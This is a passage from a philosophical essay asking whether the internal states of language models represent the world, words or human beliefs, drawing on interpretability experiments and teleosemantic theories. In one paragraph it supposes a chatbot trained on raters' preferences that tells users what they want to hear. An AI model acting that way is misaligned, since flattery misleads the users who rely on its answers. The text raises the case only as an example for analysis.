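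Much as the surgeon's electrode produced P, researchers can insert a pattern that the input would not itself produce. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses an experiment of this kind by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a model had to name the capital of Poland, certain stages of its processing added a particular vector to the activations. Without this step, it would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". The researchers extracted the vector and added it while the model was processing other prompts. The model's answers then tended to shift from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Often the vector only moved the capital up the list of likely answers, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

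Newer methods let researchers find patterns without choosing a property to look for in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many patterns, only a few of which occur at a time. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, researchers used this technique in 2024 to find thousands of interpretable patterns in the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some responded to specific people, places or things, both in pictures and in text in several languages, and researchers could steer the model's output by strengthening them.

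In 2025, two papers traced how such patterns work together in another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered some factual questions by combining facts it had stored separately. When it wrote verse, patterns for a rhyming word occurred before it wrote the line leading up to that word. The core patterns for a concept were the same in English, French and Chinese, and separate parts of the network put the result into a particular language. By 2026, researchers had trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

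These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model merely links each word with the words that usually follow it. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open exactly what the models represent.

### A pattern for Einstein

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations, E, that occurs in a chatbot whenever the text mentions Albert Einstein. It occurs for his name in several alphabets and for "the physicist who proposed general relativity", but not for other physicists. When researchers erase E, the chatbot gets questions about Einstein wrong. When they insert it while the chatbot is writing a recipe, the recipe mentions Einstein. The example is imaginary, but E resembles patterns found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

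A real counterpart of E might be untidy. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) treats reference as a profile of descriptions, inferences and uses. On this view, a network has to spread each profile over many numbers that it also uses for other profiles. That may be right, but it leaves open what E is a profile of.

E might represent Einstein himself, what people believe about him, or facts about words, such as which words tend to appear near "Einstein". Like P, E resembles a name and can't be wrong on its own, so these answers differ only when E is part of something larger. The phrase "Nice work, Einstein" helps to separate facts about words from beliefs, because people say it to someone who has done something stupid, although hardly anyone thinks Einstein was stupid. Many people also believe the myth that he failed mathematics at school, which helps to separate beliefs about Einstein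 from Einstein himself.

| What E concerns | A state linking E with stupidity | A state linking E with failing mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Which words appear together | Correct | Correct |
| What people believe | Mistaken | Correct |
| Einstein | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Inserting E doesn't show which of its three readings is right. If E only recorded which words go with "Einstein", adding it to the recipe would still make those words more likely. A researcher could also ask the chatbot whether it notices an added concept and, if so, which one. The test would need some trials with no added concept, and the chatbot would have to answer before writing anything about Einstein, or it might work out the answer from its own text. But passing the test wouldn't show which reading is right either, because we would expect the answer "Einstein" under all three.

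The causal chain from Einstein to the network runs through people's beliefs and then their words, so the distality problem arises again. Theories that rely only on probabilities, such as one on which E means whatever raises its probability most, favour the words over Einstein. But that theory would also favour the image on Ben's retina over Anna, so it gives us little reason to think that E means the words.

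### Rewarding true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a network's vectors could be about anything except patterns in language. They argue that connecting a word with pictures or with other words inside the system can't be the whole answer, because those pictures and words need a connection to the world too. Their solution combines information with function:

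1. A state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it did so.
2. People who live in the world wrote the text that models learn from, so a model's states can carry information about the world.
3. Preference fine-tuning rewards true answers, and which answers are true depends on the world.
4. Fine-tuning therefore preserves some states because they carry information about the world.
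5. Therefore, some states of fine-tuned models are about things in the world.

In preference fine-tuning, people rank answers by standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness. Engineers use the rankings to train a second network to predict how people would rank any answer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with that network. If this process preserved E because E helped the chatbot give true answers about Einstein, then E is about Einstein, and the chatbot misrepresents him when it repeats the myth about mathematics.

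The information in step 2 is very indirect, but so is most people's information about enriched uranium, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people can still think about it. Williams sees a significant hurdle in the fact that people often write about absent, past or fictional things. A word is therefore a poor sign that the thing it names is nearby. This matters less for Einstein, since the useful information is about what he did, not where he is.

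In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone may be enough in some limited domains. Training on board games rewards only correct predictions, but the legal moves depend on the position, so training favours states that track it. This seems right about Othello, though it may not extend far. A list of moves determines the position, whereas no amount of text determines what marks Einstein got at school. And because the list determines the position even if nobody ever puts a disc on a board, a state that tracks the position may only be tracking a complicated feature of the list. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly compare the rules of Othello to a grammar.

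Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, objects that the argument would apply to any PID controller, a common device that can keep an oven's temperature steady, for example. Engineers adjust these devices until they work, so their inner states also seem to have the right history. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that content requires a mind or understanding, so they could accept this, just as some functional theorists accept that plants represent things. But if an oven's controller can have states with content, it is less impressive that a chatbot has them.

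Step 4 is more vulnerable because pre-training produces E before fine-tuning begins, and fine-tuning might leave E alone and change only the chatbot's style. A defender can reply that selection can preserve traits as well as create them, as it does with hearts. That reply works if the chatbot would have lost rewards without E. To test whether truth matters, engineers could fine-tune one copy of a model to give true answers and another to give popular false ones. If both copies kept the same inner states and differed only at a late stage that selects what to say, rewarding truth would not explain why those states survived, which would cast doubt on step 4.

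### Statistics first, beliefs later

*The Vector Grounding Problem* assumes that rewarding truthfulness ties a model to the facts. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses teleosemantics to reach a different conclusion. It holds that the states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning then redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express these in text and in their judgements of a model's answers. One way to set out the reasoning is as follows:

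1. What a state represents depends on what training preserved it for tracking.
2. Pre-training rewards correct predictions of the next token, which depend on which words occur together.
3. Fine-tuning rewards answers that people approve of, and their approval depends on what they believe.
4. Therefore, pre-trained states represent facts about words, and fine-tuned states represent what people believe.

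The myth about Einstein's schooldays illustrates step 3. If the people who rank answers believe the myth, they will reward the chatbot for repeating it and penalise denials. The facts about Einstein affect the reward only through these people's beliefs. On this view, E starts in the first row of the table, and fine-tuning moves it to the second.

But similar reasoning seems to apply to schoolchildren. A teacher who believes the myth about Einstein will give a pupil a mark for writing it, yet the pupil then has a false belief about Einstein, not a true belief about what the teacher thinks. A defender could answer that the pupil was able to think about people before the lesson, whereas a network has only its training. That difference is real, but the argument then depends on what else the network lacks, not just on who gives the rewards.

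Another reply is that people usually approve of true answers because they know a good deal and can look things up. Neander holds that a visual system responds to objects by responding to light, and one could argue that training likewise responds to truth by responding to approval. However, truth is the engineers' aim, and the training procedure itself would run equally well if people rewarded flattery.

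An experiment described by Goldstein and Levinstein also challenges step 2. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to carry information about how probable each hidden state was, in an orderly geometrical arrangement. They also carried information about what would happen beyond the next token. Training on a sequence can therefore produce states that track the process that generated it. But the network can estimate those probabilities only from the sequence it has seen so far, so a critic could still describe its activations as an excellent summary of statistics.

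The claim about beliefs would be weaker if fine-tuning favoured accurate states even where the people ranking answers were wrong. Suppose they all accept the myth that Einstein failed mathematics at school, but training on their rankings still strengthens a state that links him with success at mathematics, because that state helps answer thousands of other questions. Their belief about his schooldays would then poorly explain why the state survived.

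Engineers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a test. The result doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A state that remains after this kind of training is more plausibly about what the code does than E is about Einstein.

### What a word embedding describes

The first row of the table is most plausible at the point where text enters a network. An embedding is the vector that a system assigns to a word, in the simplest case regardless of the rest of the sentence. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* analyses one method of producing embeddings, using a version of teleosemantics that, like Millikan's, looks at the systems that use a state. Mallory's abstract for an earlier talk, published by Umeå University, applies the approach to Word2Vec, an early method from 2013 that involves no fine-tuning and none of the later mechanisms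 that relate the words of a sentence to one another.

Word2Vec adjusts each word's vector until the vectors are good at predicting which words appear near which. For this method, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What a representation describes depends on what must be true for the system that uses it to succeed.
2. The system that uses these embeddings predicts which words appear near each other.
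3. It succeeds because the embeddings match the contexts in which the words appear.
4. Therefore, the embedding for "Einstein" describes the contexts in which "Einstein" appears.

Mallory calls embeddings "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for signs that describe and direct at the same time. A beaver's splash means there is danger and gets other beavers to dive. Similarly, an embedding describes a word's contexts and directs a prediction.

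The account also offers an explanation of why subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the embedding for "queen". Mallory holds that changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what the embeddings represent. If embeddings represent contexts rather than things such as kings and queens, the arithmetic could work because the contexts of "king" and "queen" differ in much the same way as those of "man" and "woman".

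Mallory's conclusion seems right for a system like Word2Vec. One could object that Einstein is largely responsible for the contexts in which his name appears, so the embedding's content may extend beyond words, just as a frog's state can arguably mean food although only the fly's appearance affects the frog's eyes. But the frog needs actual food, whereas Word2Vec would succeed equally well if everything people had written about Einstein were false. Even so, it doesn't follow that E is about words, because E forms over many later stages of processing, in a model that has also been fine-tuned.

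A result would count against Mallory if training produced an embedding that fitted the facts about Einstein instead of one that fitted the word's contexts better. This is practically impossible with Word2Vec, because its training uses only the contexts. An experiment could more easily undermine the claim that E is about words, by showing that later stages use E in ways that help with true answers but not with likely ones.

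### A correspondence the system can exploit

Another approach looks at how a network's states relate to one another. Williams describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared the activations that different colour words produced in three models. The similarities among these activations partly matched the similarities among colours as people see them. The match was modest but statistically significant. Williams thinks such a match is not enough for content:

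1. Almost any structure corresponds to a great many others, so correspondence alone doesn't make one represent another.
2. A correspondence can help to give states their content only if the system exploits it. This requires its processing to respond to the relations among its inner states, and its success at a task to depend on how well those relations match the relations among things outside.
3. Training history determines what counts as success. For a model with only pre-training, success is a probable continuation of the text. For one with preference fine-tuning, it can also be a true answer.
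4. Therefore, a correspondence with the world gives a model's states content about the world only if that correspondence, and not just a correspondence with word statistics, explains the model's success.

Under the first requirement in step 2, any slight differences in colour among brain cells don't represent anything, because nothing in the brain responds to them. The second requirement excludes matches that don't explain what the animal can do. A frog's brain responds to differences in its cells' activity, and these could by chance match the distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies. The experiment with capitals suggests that some language models respond to relations between vectors, so they may meet the first requirement.

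To show why the definition of success matters, Williams imagines that Poland makes Kraków its capital and few people have heard the news. A model that answers "Warsaw" still succeeds if its task is to continue the text as people would, but fails if its task is to tell the truth.

Williams also proposes a way to test whether a model represents facts about the world or only the statistics of words. Writers may mention Nigeria together with Lagos more often than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to more closely match either the real country-capital pairs or the most common word pairs, and see which change improved its performance more. They would have to judge a pre-trained model by how probable its answers were and a fine-tuned one by how true they were. If matching the word pairs always helped at least as much, even in models fine-tuned for truth, this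 test would give us no reason to think that the models represent countries and not just words.

Chen and colleagues carried out part of such a test in 2023. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, then pushed the activations towards or away from the pattern that fitted the city's real position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little. Williams notes that neither model had gone through preference fine-tuning, so the test should have measured whether their answers were probable rather than correct. Chen and colleagues didn't try the same adjustments with word statistics.

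Even a complete test would not settle whether E represents Einstein in particular. The relations among a network's states could place E near the patterns for other physicists, and between Newton's and Hawking's in order of birth. But a fictional physicist with the same dates and colleagues would fit that place equally well. Correspondence seems better suited to colours and cities, which we can largely identify by their relations to one another. It probably can't pick out one man without the history of his name. Williams can accept this, since the account treats correspondence as only part of what gives some states their content.

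### Functions without a training history

Coelho Mollo and Millière, their critics at ICML and Williams all rely on a network's history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that this is a mistake for things that people make and use. "Metasemantics" here means the theory of what gives a state its content. The alternative is:

1. An AI system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do.
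2. A part's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows about it.
3. A part that has the function of carrying information about something represents that thing, and misrepresents it when the part fails to carry the information.
4. Therefore, if people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, and E contributes by carrying information about Einstein, E represents Einstein, whatever the chatbot's training rewarded.

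Engineers don't write E into a network and may never have heard of it, so the second step may seem doubtful. The paper defends it by comparison with ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but the paper argues that resisting cracks was still the minerals' function, because the Romans wanted concrete that would survive in the sea.

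On this account, researchers have to find out what E contributes, so nobody can give E a content just by labelling it, as the neuroscientist labels P. But E's content still depends on people's intentions, which already have content. The account therefore gives E only derived content and can't explain how any content first arose. This limit may not matter to someone who wants a theory only of artefacts.

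Another problem for the account is that people use the same chatbot for different purposes. A student might use it to revise physics, and a comedian might use it to write absurd lives of scientists. E may serve the student by carrying accurate information about Einstein, and it may serve the comedian by carrying popular myths about him. Defenders of the account need to specify whose purpose counts or accept that what E represents changes with the user. The account does deal easily with a chatbot version of Swampman. If an exact copy of a trained network came about by chance, its states would have content as soon as people put it to use.

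The main argument for the proposal is that it fits how researchers study networks. They usually want to know how a part affects the tasks people now use the model for, not what its training happened to reward. The proposal would therefore be weaker if researchers regularly needed the training history to say what a state represents. Suppose a chatbot tells users what they want to hear because the people who ranked its answers liked flattery. Suppose also that researchers could predict its errors only by treating some inner state as representing what the user believes, and that no current purpose gave the state that function. The etiological account would then explain more than the proposal does. A defender could reply that the training history explains how the fault arose, but that it counts as a fault because of the users' purposes.

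### Cameras, robots and frogs

Einstein can't appear in front of a chatbot that deals only in text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network's states to be about the world. They imagine a brain implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything a person perceives and does over a lifetime. Engineers then train a network to predict what comes next in the recordings of millions of people. Its data would be much richer than text, but like a language model it would learn only from records of other people's encounters with the world. A network that learns from photographs might also represent only patterns of pixels. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't help either if the model only translates instructions into commands for a separate system.

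Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in recent models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. These models learn from images, language, actions and information about the robot's body. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that at least some of the models' states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that have the right result in the world.

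A delivery robot might be trained with a reward only when a parcel reaches Anna, which a lock registers when she opens it with her key. A state that guides the robot to her then has a function that concerns Anna. If the robot hands the parcel to her sister Clara, it makes a mistake, no matter how alike the two look to its camera. The reward does not depend on word statistics or anybody's beliefs. But if the robot instead learned by copying a human operator's recorded movements, training rewarded agreement with the operator. This raises the challenge about human beliefs in a new form, because a robot that copied the operator's mistakes would have done exactly what its training rewarded.

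Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, doubts that teleosemantics applies to language models at all:

1. The theory owes its plausibility to animals such as frogs. The world itself selects their inner states, and their survival depends on getting things right.
2. Training selects a language model's states for producing suitable text, by standards that come from the people who judge it.
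3. A fly affects a frog's brain directly, and the response stops when the fly goes, but things in the world affect a language model only through what people have written about them.
4. Therefore, conditions that are enough to connect a frog's states with the world are not enough for a language model's.

Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a chatbot to Mars. The word "outside" soon makes the settlers think of a place where they would die, but the chatbot keeps recommending a walk outside for fresh air. Its advice changes only when engineers train it on text the settlers have written.

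The chatbot is certainly out of date, but it seems it must be about something to be out of date. Cojocariu compares it to a map of Earth taken to Mars, which is still a map of Earth. But the comparison doesn't settle the matter, because a map has only derived content.

Step 3 would also exclude too much if it ruled out every thought about something a person has never encountered. Ben has never met Einstein, but he can think about him. Cojocariu could answer that Ben has met other people and can build on those encounters, whereas a language model has never encountered anything. This distinction is reasonable and resembles the one between the network and the schoolchild.

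Cojocariu holds that a connection with the world grows out of an organism's own successive encounters, in which something matters to the organism, and not out of training on large batches of data. Adding a camera wouldn't meet this requirement. The delivery robot meets part of it, since its state responds to Anna while she is there, and it succeeds or fails in a real street. But nothing is at stake for the robot, which doesn't go hungry if it misses her. It is unclear why that should affect what its state is about, since Ben would be mistaken if he took Clara for Anna even on a day when he didn't care whom he waved to.

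Cojocariu also holds that no test in language could distinguish a real connection with the world from a good enough command of language, so hardly any result with a chatbot could count against the view. Robots would allow a better test. Engineers could let one robot learn from its own encounters, one at a time, and train another on recordings of the same encounters in large batches. If both ended up with the same inner states, and these functioned in the same way when the robots met Anna or Clara, it would be hard to argue that only the first robot's states had any connection with her.
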